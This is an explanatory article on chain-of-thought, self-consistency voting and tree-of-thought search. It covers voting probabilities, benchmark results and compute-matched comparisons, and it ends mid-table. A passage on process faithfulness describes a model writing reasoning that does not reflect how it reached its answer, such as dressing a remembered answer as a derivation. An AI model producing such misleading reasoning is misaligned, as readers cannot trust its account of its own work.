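# Do self-consistency and tree-of-thought prompting reliably improve language-model reasoning?

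## How chain-of-thought, voting and branching search work

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer a question by continuing its text. On problems that take several steps, having the model write out the steps before the answer often helps. This is called chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, and two more elaborate techniques build on it. Self-consistency runs the same question through the model many times and picks the most common final answer. Tree-of-thought (ToT) branches into several partial solutions and continues from the ones that look best. Both use more computation than a single chain, sometimes many times more.

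Much turns on details that are easy to skip, such as how a program counts votes, or what a given study means by "tree-of-thought".

### Tokens, temperature and greedy decoding

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule then picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation for the next position. The same model can run with different decoding rules.

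One rule is to sample: draw the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the likeliest token. The model gives each token a raw score $z_i$, and at temperature $T$ the token's probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose a model can choose between only two tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become roughly 0.94 and 0.06, and at temperature 2 roughly 0.67 and 0.33.

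Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, as sampling does when the temperature approaches zero. The same prompt then almost always gives the same output, though tiny numerical differences between runs can change the choice when two tokens are nearly tied. Greedy decoding can miss the most likely text overall, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out. For example, if the most likely first token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.5, the pair has probability 0.30. Another first token with probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9 would give 0.36, but greedy decoding misses this pair because it has already chosen the other first token.

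### One chain

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put worked examples in the prompt before the real question. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The sample solution explains that two cans of three make six and that 5 + 6 = 11 before giving 11 as the answer. After eight such examples (the number they used for most of their arithmetic tests), a large enough model tends to work through the next question in the same way. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), a bare instruction such as "Let's think step by step" can have the same effect without examples. Many newer models, called reasoning models, learn during training to write a long chain before they answer, even without an instruction to do so.

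"Plain CoT" here means one reasoning chain per question. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) includes an example question that shows how this can go wrong. Henry takes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. How far does he ride between the stops? The second stop is at mile 45, so the answer is 25 miles.

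Google's PaLM model, decoding greedily, generated a solution in which Henry stopped after 20 of the 60 miles and so rode 60 − 20 = 40 miles between the stops. The subtraction is correct, but 40 miles is the distance from the first stop to the finish. A model may correct an error like this later in the chain, but nothing in the procedure makes it do so.

### A vote over many chains

Self-consistency changes the decoding but not the prompt. The program samples N chains independently, at a temperature above zero so that they differ, and compares their final answers. In the problem about Henry's trip, two of PaLM's sampled chains reached 25 in different ways. One computed 60 − 20 − 15, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

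Suppose the program draws five chains, which end in "25", "40", "25 miles", "25" and, in one case, nothing, because the text hit its length limit. The program first extracts the answers. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is". It then has to treat "25" and "25 miles" as the same answer, which gives three votes for 25 and one for 40, and it returns 25. In symbols, if $a_i$ is the answer of chain $i$, the program returns

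$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a],$$

where the term in the sum is 1 when chain $i$ gave the answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. The reasoning itself has no vote. A muddled chain that stumbles onto 25 counts for exactly as much as a sound one.

Papers usually call this a majority vote, though the winner only needs more votes than any single rival, so the result depends on how the wrong answers are spread. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, consider a pool of 20 responses, eight of them correct, and draw nine at random to vote. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong responses all give the same answer and 97.8% of the time if they all give different answers, even though the share of correct responses is the same. As N grows, the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often, right or wrong.

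Voting also requires rules for ties and for outputs with no usable answer. If the vote is tied, as when four chains split two against two, Gui and colleagues pick at random among the tied answers, while Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, takes whichever comes first in alphabetical order. Gui and colleagues count an output with no usable answer as an abstention, which uses up one of the N samples without adding a vote. Bahuguna drops such outputs before the vote. They could also be counted together as a single wrong answer, but if there are many of them, they can outvote the correct answer. Because these choices can change measured accuracy a lot, Gui and colleagues want researchers to report the processing rule along with the score.

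Voting also needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers, option letters or yes-or-no verdicts. Two essays will almost never be identical, so a vote over essays would need another measure of agreement.

### A search over partial solutions

Voting uses only finished answers, whereas tree-of-thought also evaluates partial solutions. Tree-of-thought builds a solution from "thoughts", chunks of reasoning that may each be a sentence or a line of calculation, and its state at any point is the question plus the thoughts so far. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) divide the method into a proposer, which generates candidate next steps, and an evaluator, which decides whether to continue or abandon a branch. The same language model often does both, with a different prompt for each.

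The proposer generates only a handful of possible next steps because it can't list them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a ten-token step could take $100{,}000^{10} = 10^{50}$ forms. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) describes two ways to get candidates: sample each one separately, or ask for several different options in one call. Separate samples can be near-copies of each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by assigning each branch a different kind of reasoning move.

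On Henry's trip a small search might go like this:

1. **Propose.** The model offers three first steps: (a) the second stop is at mile 60 − 15 = 45; (b) after the first stop, 60 − 20 = 40 miles remain; (c) the second stop is at mile 15.
2. **Score.** The evaluator reads the question with each candidate attached and rates how promising it looks, say 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2.
3. **Prune.** The program keeps the best two and discards (c).
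4. **Expand.** From (a) the proposer continues "45 − 20 = 25". From (b) it might continue "40 − 15 = 25", or else "so the answer is 40". The evaluator scores these too, and the program returns the finished solution with the highest score.

This version moves level by level and keeps a fixed number of branches, a method called beam search. The other common version goes depth-first, following one branch until it finishes or looks hopeless. If the program had followed (c), it would soon have put Henry's second stop before his first. The evaluator should rate that very low, and the program would then backtrack to the question and try another branch. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes both versions as classical search with the language model supplying the scores.

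Candidate (b) is the step PaLM's greedy chain took before reaching the wrong answer. The statement is true, and it leads to the right answer as long as the next step subtracts 15. So the evaluator has to estimate whether a partial solution will lead to the right answer, which is harder than checking whether a sentence is correct.

Voting and search need more model calls than plain CoT. Plain CoT makes one call, and a five-sample vote makes five. The search above, for a problem with only two steps, makes three calls for proposals and nine for scoring, or 12 in total, if each proposal call lists several options. It needs 18 if the program samples every candidate separately.

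### Two different things called tree-of-thought

In that search, an ordinary computer program stores the branches, compares their scores and selects which text goes back to the model. Another technique with almost the same name uses much less computation. In May 2023, the software release *Using Tree-of-Thought Prompting to boost ChatGPT's reasoning* (2023) put ideas from the search framework into a prompt. A single request asks the model to reason as if it were exploring several branches, and the model replies with one piece of text.

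*Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024), which tested chatbots on university course questions, prints a prompt of this type that instructs the model to imagine three different experts, who each write down one step and share it with the group. Any expert who notices a mistake must admit it and start another tree of thought, and the experts continue until they agree on an answer. *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025), on classifying transcripts of patients' speech, also uses three simulated experts and describes the arrangement as a tree of depth 2 and breadth 3. The "Tree of Thoughts" prompt in *WSC+* (2024) uses no experts and instructs the model to criticise its first step and begin a new train of thought if something is wrong.

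*StyleBench* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares five reasoning styles across 15 models. Its tree-of-thought is also a prompt template, run in a single pass at temperature zero. In the paper's example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Branch 1 tries 10 cents for the ball and fails the check, branches 2 and 3 find 5 cents, and 5 cents wins the vote two to one. The model writes all three branches and the vote in a single output.

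Some studies fall between voting and branching search. *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models* (2024) uses one prompt to have the model list possible answers to a puzzle about what a character believes, and another to have it choose among them by a vote of three simulated agents. This separates proposing answers from evaluating them, but it doesn't build a solution step by step.

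The three-experts prompt produces all its branches in a single output, so the model conditions the second "expert" on the first expert's text and the branches aren't independent. No program enforces the pruning either, so a branch is abandoned only if the model writes that it is wrong. The prompt uses little more compute than plain CoT, whereas a real tree search can use dozens of times as much. Because of these differences, a score for one method is weak evidence about the other. Quite a few papers that report on "tree-of-thought" have tested only the prompt.

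### What to compare with, and on which questions

Four sets of test questions come up again and again in this literature:

- GSM8K: grade-school mathematics word problems with a single number as the answer. Henry's bike trip is one of them.
- MATH-500: 500 competition-style mathematics problems from a larger collection called MATH.
- GPQA Diamond: 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics.
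- Game of 24: a puzzle in which the player combines four given numbers by arithmetic to make 24, as in 1 × 2 × 3 × 4.

The first three suit voting because each question has one correct answer. In Game of 24, several different expressions can be correct, so correct solutions may split the vote. The game suits tree search better because the steps are short and a checker can verify a finished solution instantly.

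Whether a method improves on plain CoT depends on how plain CoT is run and scored. Wang and colleagues compared self-consistency with a single greedy chain when they introduced it. Bahuguna compares voting with single-sample accuracy, the chance that one randomly sampled chain ends in the right answer. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* that greedy decoding scored higher than sampling on most of the tasks they tried, which makes it the tougher baseline on those tasks. A third option is to give the simpler method as much compute as the more elaborate one.

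The verdict on a method can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose an elaborate method answers 58 out of 100 questions correctly, while the average single sample gets 55, the greedy chain gets 60, and a plain vote using as many tokens as the elaborate method gets 63. The method can accurately be described as three points better than CoT if the baseline is the average sample, two points worse than CoT if it is the greedy chain, or five points worse than a vote that uses the same number of tokens.

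The same thing happens within a single question. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to Henry's question, 25, in 40% of samples and the wrong answer, 40, in 50% of them. A vote over many samples will almost always return 40, so accuracy on this question falls from 40% with a single sample to nearly zero with voting. If the greedy chain also answered 40, voting makes almost no difference compared with greedy decoding.

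The average gain over many questions doesn't show how many correct answers a method spoils. A method that corrects eight answers in 100 and spoils five has the same net gain as one that corrects three and spoils none, but a user might reasonably prefer the second. A method's help rate is the share of questions whose answers it changes from wrong to right, and its harm rate is the share it changes from right to wrong. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) uses the terms "rescue" and "regression" for individual changes of these kinds, but its baseline is the majority vote instead of a single chain.

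Comparing methods at equal compute also requires a unit of measurement. *Reasoning in Token Economies* considers model calls, tokens and price, and favours tokens as the best all-round measure. Calls are easy to count in advance but can mislead, because a provider may charge for reading the prompt only once when a program draws 20 samples from it, while a tree search repeatedly resends the question and the growing partial solution. The total should also include the compute used by the evaluator, so Wei and colleagues propose in their tree-search survey that papers report generation, evaluation, outside verification and elapsed time separately.

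### Overthinking, and two kinds of faithfulness

Bamberger and colleagues use "overthinking" to describe reasoning steps that degenerate after the model has in effect settled on its answer. Guo and colleagues suppose that beyond a certain point additional reasoning "may be unnecessary or harmful". Overthinking is wasteful if it only uses extra compute, as when the chain reaches 25 miles, derives it twice more and stops. It is harmful if it makes the answer worse, as when the chain reaches 25, adds speculation that Henry doubled back, and ends on 35. Both kinds can also occur in voting and tree search. Telling them apart requires knowing the answer before the extra work, which a final score doesn't record.

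The doubling back also shows a lack of input fidelity, since the question never mentions it. Reasoning has input fidelity when it asserts only what the given text states or implies. This standard makes sense for a word problem or a contract, but less so for a question that calls for outside knowledge. One such question was whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States. A chain sampled from PaLM gave that city's population as about 88,000 and that of Albany, New York as about 95,000. Neither figure was in the question, and Wang and colleagues note that neither was exactly correct, but the chain still reached the right answer, which was no.

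Process faithfulness, a different property, is whether the written reasoning reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Wei and colleagues, who introduced chain-of-thought prompting, wrote that a chain suggests how the model might have arrived at an answer, but that fully characterising the computation behind it remained an open question. A chain can be faithful to the input without being faithful to the process, or the reverse. A model might recall Henry's puzzle from its training data and write a subtraction that leads to the remembered 25, which would be true to the input but misleading about the process. Or it might invent a detour, rely on it and say so, which would be true to the process but not to the input. A reader could catch the invented detour by checking the chain against the question, but couldn't tell from the text that the answer was remembered.

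## The view that more reasoning paths give better answers

Researchers who expect more reasoning paths to help point out that one bad step can ruin a single chain. PaLM's greedy solution to Henry's bike trip, for instance, never recovered from one. A second sample might make the same mistake, misread a different number, or make no mistake. Mistakes can lead to many different wrong numbers, while sound solutions to the bike problem all end at 25. Wang and colleagues based self-consistency on this difference. They hypothesized that correct chains, even when they reason differently, agree on the final answer more often than incorrect chains do. If so, choosing the most common answer will filter out many mistakes without anyone having to find them.

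The case for tree search rests on problems where a bad first step puts the right answer out of reach. A chain that takes such a step continues to a wrong answer, and voting helps only if enough other chains started better. A tree search can drop the bad start after one step and use the rest of its compute on other paths.

### What voting does to the odds

Take a question with only two possible answers, and suppose the model gives the right one in 60% of its samples. A vote of five is right when three, four or five of the samples are right. Three right samples can fall in 10 different arrangements, four in five arrangements, and five in only one, so the probability is

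$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.683.$$

If a model is right in 60% of its independent samples, a majority vote over five samples is right 68.3% of the time. This rises to about 75% with 11 samples and about 98% with 101. But if the model is right in only 40% of its samples, the majority is right 31.7% of the time with five samples, about 25% with 11, and about 2% with 101.

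With more than two possible answers, the right one doesn't need half of the samples. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling*, proved what happens to the accuracy of a vote as the number of samples N grows:

$$\lim_{N\to\infty} \Pr(\text{vote is right}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the right answer is the single commonest,} \\ 1/k & \text{if it ties with others, } k \text{ answers in all,} \\ 0 & \text{if some wrong answer is commoner.} \end{cases}$$

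*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) explains this with a short proof based on the law of large numbers. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer, so the most probable answer eventually gets the most votes. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the right answer has a probability of 0.3, three wrong answers have 0.2 each, and a fourth has 0.1. A vote over enough samples is almost always right, even though a single sample is wrong 70% of the time.

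Scattered errors also help a small vote, as they did in Gui and colleagues' pool of 20 responses. If the model is right 60% of the time, Liu and colleagues' formula gives a vote of five an accuracy of 76.9% when the mistakes split evenly between two wrong answers, and 68.3% when they all land on the same one. The 8.6-point difference comes from votes in which only two samples are right. The right answer loses these votes if the three wrong samples agree, but if they split two to one, it ties for first place and wins half the time.

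How many votes it takes depends on the lead. Suppose the model can give $m$ different answers, and the commonest is ahead of the runner-up by $\gamma$ in probability. According to a bound in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), a vote of N samples returns the commonest answer with probability at least

$$1-(m-1)\,e^{-N\gamma^2/2}.$$

For the 60–40 question, the lead is 0.2, and the bound guarantees at least 86% with 100 votes. The true figure is about 98%, so the bound is conservative, but it shows that halving the lead quadruples the number of votes needed for the same guarantee.

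A benchmark contains questions of both kinds. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 two-answer questions correctly in 60% of samples and the other 30 correctly in 40%. A single sample scores 54% on average, a vote of five 57.3%, and a very large vote 70%. The 70% is the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common, and Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, identify this share as the level at which voting saturates. The overall score can therefore rise from 54% to 70% while accuracy on the 30 harder questions falls from 40% towards zero. A defender of voting can accept this as long as the first group is larger.

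### The first results for self-consistency

In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested voting on models from four families, the largest being PaLM, with 540 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They drew 40 samples per question, averaged the results over ten runs, and compared them with those from one greedy chain. On GSM8K, voting raised PaLM's score from 56.5% to 74.4%. The best earlier score they cite was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that used extra training on such problems and a second model to check its solutions, neither of which voting needed.

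The other models gained too, though the weakest gained less. LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, rose from 17.1% to 27.7% on the same questions, and UL2, with 20 billion, rose from 4.1% to 7.3%. Voting can't do much for a model that almost never finds the answer. On a puzzle that involves joining the last letters of four words, UL2 scored zero with or without voting, and LaMDA stayed at 8.2%.

In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues shuffled the worked examples in LaMDA's prompt 40 times, decoded each version greedily, and took a vote. This reached only 19.2% on GSM8K, against 27.7% for a vote over 40 sampled chains. Both methods used the same number of votes, so the sampled chains probably did better because their reasoning was more varied. Most of the benefit came from the first few chains, and Wang and colleagues suggest starting with five or ten.

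Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that PaLM assigned to the chain, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1%, no better than counting every vote equally, because PaLM assigned similar probabilities to correct and incorrect chains. Agreement between chains therefore provided information about correctness that PaLM's probabilities did not. Low agreement was also a rough warning sign of error, since accuracy was lower on questions where fewer samples agreed with the winning answer.

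Perhaps the most striking results are on tasks where writing out the reasoning had made PaLM worse. Three of these tasks ask whether one sentence follows from another. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Direct answer | One greedy chain | Vote over chains |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| e-SNLI | 85.8 | 81.0 | 88.4 |
| RTE | 84.8 | 79.1 | 86.3 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 69.1 | 68.8 | 78.5 |

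On e-SNLI, PaLM scored 4.8 points lower with a single reasoning chain than with a direct answer, but a vote over many chains beat the direct answer. This suggests that the chains contained useful reasoning but that any one of them was unreliable. However, comparing a vote over many chains with a single direct answer is uneven. A vote over sampled direct answers would show how much of the improvement came from reasoning rather than voting.

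PaLM is long out of date, but voting has also improved newer models. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, found that voting over five samples raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems from 78% to 90%. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) reports that, for small models on GSM8K and MATH-500, voting over five samples beat greedy decoding by 1.5 to 7 percentage points in seven of eight tests and did 3 points worse in the other. Each test had 200 questions, so the smallest gain amounts to three extra correct answers.

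### Abandoning a bad first step

The best-known evidence for branching comes from *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced tree-of-thought search. It tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard Game of 24 puzzles. These were numbers 901 to 1,000 in a set of 1,362 from a Game of 24 website, sorted by how long people needed to solve them.

The search takes three steps, each one line of arithmetic. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, GPT-4 might propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. The next steps could be 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and then 4 × 6 = 24. At every step, GPT-4 also rates each candidate "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" three times, and the program continues from the best five.

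| Method | Games solved | Cost per game |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direct answer, average sample | 7.3% | |
| Plain CoT, average sample | 4.0% | |
| Vote over 100 chains | 9.0% | |
| Any of 100 direct answers correct | 33% | 13 cents |
| Any of 100 chains correct | 49% | 47 cents |
| Tree search, keeping one candidate | 45% | |
| Tree search, keeping five candidates | 74% | 74 cents |

Plain CoT did worse here than answering directly, and Yao and colleagues' error analysis suggests why. About 60% of the chains had already failed after the first step, or about three words, such as "4 + 9". If the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13, that step leaves 10, 13 and 13, which can't be combined to make 24, so the chain fails whatever comes next. GPT-4 with tree search could try several first steps and abandon the hopeless ones.

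The vote over 100 chains solved only 9% of the games, although at least one of the 100 chains was correct in 49%. So in roughly 40 games, the model found a solution that the vote didn't select. This may be partly because votes were split among different correct expressions. Since a program can check each solution, using any correct chain from the 100 is a realistic alternative to tree search. It is also the strongest alternative in the table, and tree search scored 25 percentage points higher.

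The search did so with a similar amount of text, generating about 5,500 tokens per game compared with about 6,700 for the 100 chains. Yao and colleagues list a higher price for the search even though they list fewer tokens for it. At the per-token rates that fit their two sampling baselines, the search should have cost about half of what they report. At either price, it is far more expensive than one plain chain.

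A second experiment tests backtracking more directly. Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 20 small crosswords, each a five-by-five grid with ten clues. The search filled in one word at a time and backtracked when the evaluator rated a remaining clue as impossible. It got 60% of the words right and completed four of the 20 grids, while plain CoT got 15.6% of the words right and completed about 1% of the grids. Without backtracking, the search got only 20% of the words right and completed one grid. That version was also limited to 20 steps, compared with 100 for the full search, so the lower step limit may account for some of the drop.

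Search can also be used on tasks whose answers can't be compared by exact match. In one writing task, GPT-4 had to produce four paragraphs that ended in four given, unrelated sentences. With search, the model drafted five plans and voted for the best, then drafted five passages from that plan and voted again. Some of the paper's authors compared pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced each. They preferred the search passage in 41 of 100 pairs and the plain CoT passage in 21, and found the other 38 pairs about equally coherent.

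Yao and colleagues chose these tasks because they were hard for GPT-4 and seemed to require planning. A simpler version of the search helped much less on more ordinary questions. It scored 90% on 100 GSM8K problems, compared with 86% for plain CoT, and 83% compared with 82% on 100 yes-or-no questions that mostly depended on outside knowledge. They acknowledge that such a search may be unnecessary where GPT-4 already does well. The Game of 24 results are strong evidence for using search on problems where an early choice can rule out a solution, but fairly weak evidence for using it on other problems.

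### Voting on medical questions

A more recent study tests voting on a subject far from arithmetic. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026), in *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, ran five small and mid-sized models on MIRAGE, a set of 7,663 multiple-choice questions on medicine and biology, with no reference text to consult. Three of the models were general-purpose versions of Gemma-3, with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters. The other two were versions of MedGemma, which is Gemma-3 with further training on medical material. Each vote used five chains. In this table, every accuracy figure has a margin of error of 1.2 percentage points either way:

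| Model | Direct answer | One chain | Five votes | Gain over one chain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MedGemma 27B | 59.9% | 61.7% | 76.9% | +15.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 55.3% | 58.4% | 61.2% | +2.8 |
| MedGemma 4B | 47.2% | 46.6% | 49.2% | +2.6 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 44.1% | 40.2% | 41.7% | +1.5 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 34.6% | 27.7% | 27.3% | −0.4 |

MedGemma 27B gained almost as much as PaLM had on GSM8K, with an eighth as many samples. The smallest models hardly gained at all. The two smallest versions of Gemma-3 did worse when they wrote out their reasoning than when they answered directly, even with voting, which had made up for such a loss in PaLM.

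Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula conclude that voting works best when a model's reasoning chains are good but variable, which is more likely in larger or specially trained models. Across 7,200 four-option questions, all five samples agreed 15.3% of the time when the winning answer was right, but only 0.7% of the time when it was wrong. When the winning answer was wrong, the samples usually spread over three or four of the options, as the scattered-errors argument predicts. Because these figures pool all five models, some of the contrast could reflect stronger models being both more accurate and more consistent.

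The 15-point gain doesn't carry over to the study's other tests. On 655 questions from medical licensing exams, voting gained MedGemma 27B only 2.8 points, within the margin of error, and Gemma-3 27B lost 1.5. Gemma-3 1B, which had gained nothing on MIRAGE, rose from 21.5% to 31.2%. On 1,000 research questions where the model could read the relevant abstract, voting lowered MedGemma 27B's score from 77.4% to 75.2% and raised MedGemma 4B's from 56.2% to 74.3%. The 4B model had scored 73.1% when it answered directly, so voting mostly recovered the accuracy it had lost with single chains, which had been unusually erratic.

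The researchers also tested an alternative to voting that used only one path. They kept prompting the model to continue reflecting until its reasoning reached 1,024 tokens, about as much text as five short chains. With this method, MedGemma 27B scored 80.1% on MIRAGE, slightly better than with voting. So at least for this model and these questions, much of the gain may have been possible without separate paths.

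### What the argument needs

For voting to work, the right answer must be the most common one on most questions, and on many standard tests it is. Liu and colleagues measured this for six models on six sets of mathematics and high-school science questions. With chain-of-thought prompting, the share of questions on which the right answer was the single most common ranged from 70.9% for Llama-3-8B to 91.2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. On the remaining questions, adding votes usually makes the results worse, and this happened more often than not with two small models on the graduate-level science questions that Bahuguna used.

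Voting also helps only when the samples disagree. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 97.4% on an official 77-question American law-school admission test, both with one sample and with five votes. Its five samples agreed on nearly all of the questions. On 1,037 other questions, voting corrected 18 answers and made no correct answers wrong, which raised GPT-5's score from 97.3% to 99.0%. The gain was small, and there was little left for voting to fix, because when one of the leading models in the study missed a question, it usually picked the same wrong option all five times.

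*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares models answering with and without a reasoning chain, and finds that the chain makes wrong answers rarer but also more alike. Stronger reasoning may therefore improve the single chain while weakening the main argument for voting, which assumes that errors scatter.

*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) shows that forcing more variety, for example with a higher temperature or a wider mix of prompts, improves a large vote only if it makes the right answer the most probable one. If it lowers the right answer's probability so that a wrong answer becomes more probable, the vote gets worse. Variety is more clearly useful when there is a way to recognise a correct answer, because then a single correct sample is enough.

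Tree search depends less on agreement and more on the quality of each step. The problem has to break into steps small enough to judge, the proposer has to suggest a good step, and the evaluator has to keep it. GPT-4 managed this on Game of 24. GPT-3.5, running nearly the same search, solved only 19% of the games, though that was well above its 3% with plain CoT. When *Reasoning in Token Economies* compared methods at equal budgets, tree search was still the better method for GPT-4 on this game, but for GPT-3.5 it did much worse than a simple vote.

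## The view that extra compute, not elaborate structure, gives the gain

Papers that introduce a new prompting method have often compared it with a single chain of thought, although the new method uses several times as much text. In Self-Refine, a typical case, the model writes an answer, then criticises and rewrites it, so three rounds take seven model calls. If the last answer is better than the first, the criticism may have helped, or any seven attempts might have done as well. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) gives rough figures of 300 tokens for one chain, 1,600 for three rounds of self-criticism, and 2,500 for a debate between three copies of a model. The tokens used for self-criticism would be enough for about five separate chains, and those used for the debate would be enough for about eight. A program could then take a vote on their answers.

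People who hold this view accept that more compute helps, but doubt that planning, self-criticism or discussion adds much beyond the effect of the compute it uses. For them, self-consistency is the baseline that more structured methods have to beat with the same compute. Because self-consistency can vote over any number of samples, its accuracy can be plotted as a curve against compute, and a more structured method is worth using only if it scores above that curve.

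### Seven strategies on one budget

In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Junlin Wang and colleagues (not the group that introduced self-consistency) made this comparison in 2024 for seven strategies. One was plain CoT with voting, and another was tree-of-thought, which they tested only on Game of 24. The other five were:

- Multi-agent debate: several copies of the model answer, read one another's answers and answer again.
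- Reflexion: the model judges its own answer, writes down what went wrong and retries.
- Plan-and-Solve: the model makes a plan before solving the problem.
- Least-to-Most: the model breaks the question into smaller ones.
- Progressive Hints: the program feeds earlier answers back to the model as hints.

The experiments used 100 questions from each of five datasets: GSM8K, MATH, TheoremQA (college-level questions that need a theorem), CSQA (commonsense questions), and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). Each method could use up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question, counting both input and output. Voting used 20 samples. Debate used six agents for three rounds, or 18 calls, and Reflexion used ten attempts with nine reflections between them, or 19 calls.

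With these budgets, voting usually did better than the more complex strategies. The exception was HotpotQA, where voting only matched debate and Reflexion, and Plan-and-Solve with a vote beat CoT with a vote. This result suggests that the wording of the prompt can matter, but it doesn't count against voting, since the winning method also used voting. With some other models and datasets, a prompt other than plain CoT also levelled off at a higher score.

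Debate and voting are the same procedure for the first six calls, because the agents haven't read each other's answers yet. From the second round on, debate gained noticeably less per call than voting. The agents' answers became more alike with each round, and Junlin Wang and colleagues suggest that this makes a group more likely to settle on a shared mistake. Later rounds also use more tokens, since every agent has to read what the others wrote. With several models, debate and Reflexion scored lower as their budgets grew. Reflexion beat voting by a wide margin when it received outside feedback on whether its answer was right, but not when it relied on GPT-4's own evaluation.

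The results also depended on whether compute was measured in calls or tokens. One custom strategy appeared to beat voting on MATH when calls were counted, but each of its calls produced several responses. It never beat a vote that used the same number of tokens.

### A rerun with error bars

Mirzaei estimates that with only 100 questions per dataset, a difference between two methods would have a margin of error of 3 to 8 percentage points. Many of the differences in question are smaller than that. The 2024 study reported neither margins of error nor significance tests, so some of its rankings could be noise.

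Mirzaei therefore repeated the comparison with three Qwen2.5 models, of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. He measured how many tokens each method actually generated, rather than giving every method the same cap, and compared each method with a vote that used the same number of tokens. He got the voting curve by drawing 16 chains per question and repeatedly taking votes among smaller samples from that pool.

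None of the 36 comparisons showed a method reliably beating the vote. In ten, the method did reliably worse, and all ten involved methods in which the model inspects its own output. Only two of those ten results remain significant after correcting for the 36 comparisons. However, the vote did better in all 18 comparisons with self-inspection methods, which would be unlikely if self-inspection made no difference.

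One of these tests, by Mirzaei, holds almost everything fixed. It has the model choose the best of eight samples and compares that choice with the most common answer among the same eight. For the smallest model, the most common answer scored 8.0 points higher on one benchmark and 11.3 on the other. For the 7B model, the gaps were only 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Methods that rewrite an answer did not catch up in the same way. At 7B, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retries still scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below a vote using the same amount of compute.

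The ordinary version of Reflexion retries only when the model judges its answer wrong. The 1.5B model judged all its answers correct, so it never retried, and the method was reduced to a single reasoning chain. It scored well for the compute it used, but because no reflection took place, the result isn't evidence about whether reflection works.

Mirzaei's results are good evidence that small models waste tokens when they reconsider their own answers, but weaker evidence that planning or debate adds nothing. With 150 questions, the margin of error on a difference is roughly 2.5 to 6 points, so the tests could easily miss a real benefit of two points.

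### Leading at three votes and trailing at five

Liu and colleagues compared eight prompting strategies on six models and six benchmarks, giving each strategy the same number of sampled answers to vote on or the same amount of money. Some elaborate prompts led when the budget was small, but as the number of samples grew, plain CoT overtook them and had the best average on all six models. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

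One of their examples is a GSM8K question. On a single sample, step-back prompting, which has the model state the relevant principles before it solves the problem, gives the right answer with probability 0.64, four percentage points better than plain CoT's 0.6. Step-back gives two wrong answers with probabilities 0.35 and 0.01, while CoT gives two with probability 0.2 each.

With three votes, the right answer can win in two ways. It can get at least two votes, or all three samples can differ and a random tie-break can choose it. If $p_1$ is the probability of the right answer and $p_2$ and $p_3$ are those of the wrong ones, the vote is right with probability

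$$\underbrace{p_1^3 + 3p_1^2(1-p_1)}_{\text{two or three right votes}} + \underbrace{2p_1p_2p_3}_{\text{three-way tie}}.$$

The second term is large only if both wrong answers are reasonably likely. With five votes, a tie means two right samples and three wrong ones that split two to one. Separating the two kinds of win shows where the reversal comes from:

| Votes | Step-back: majority | Step-back: ties | Step-back: total | CoT: majority | CoT: ties | CoT: total |
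|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
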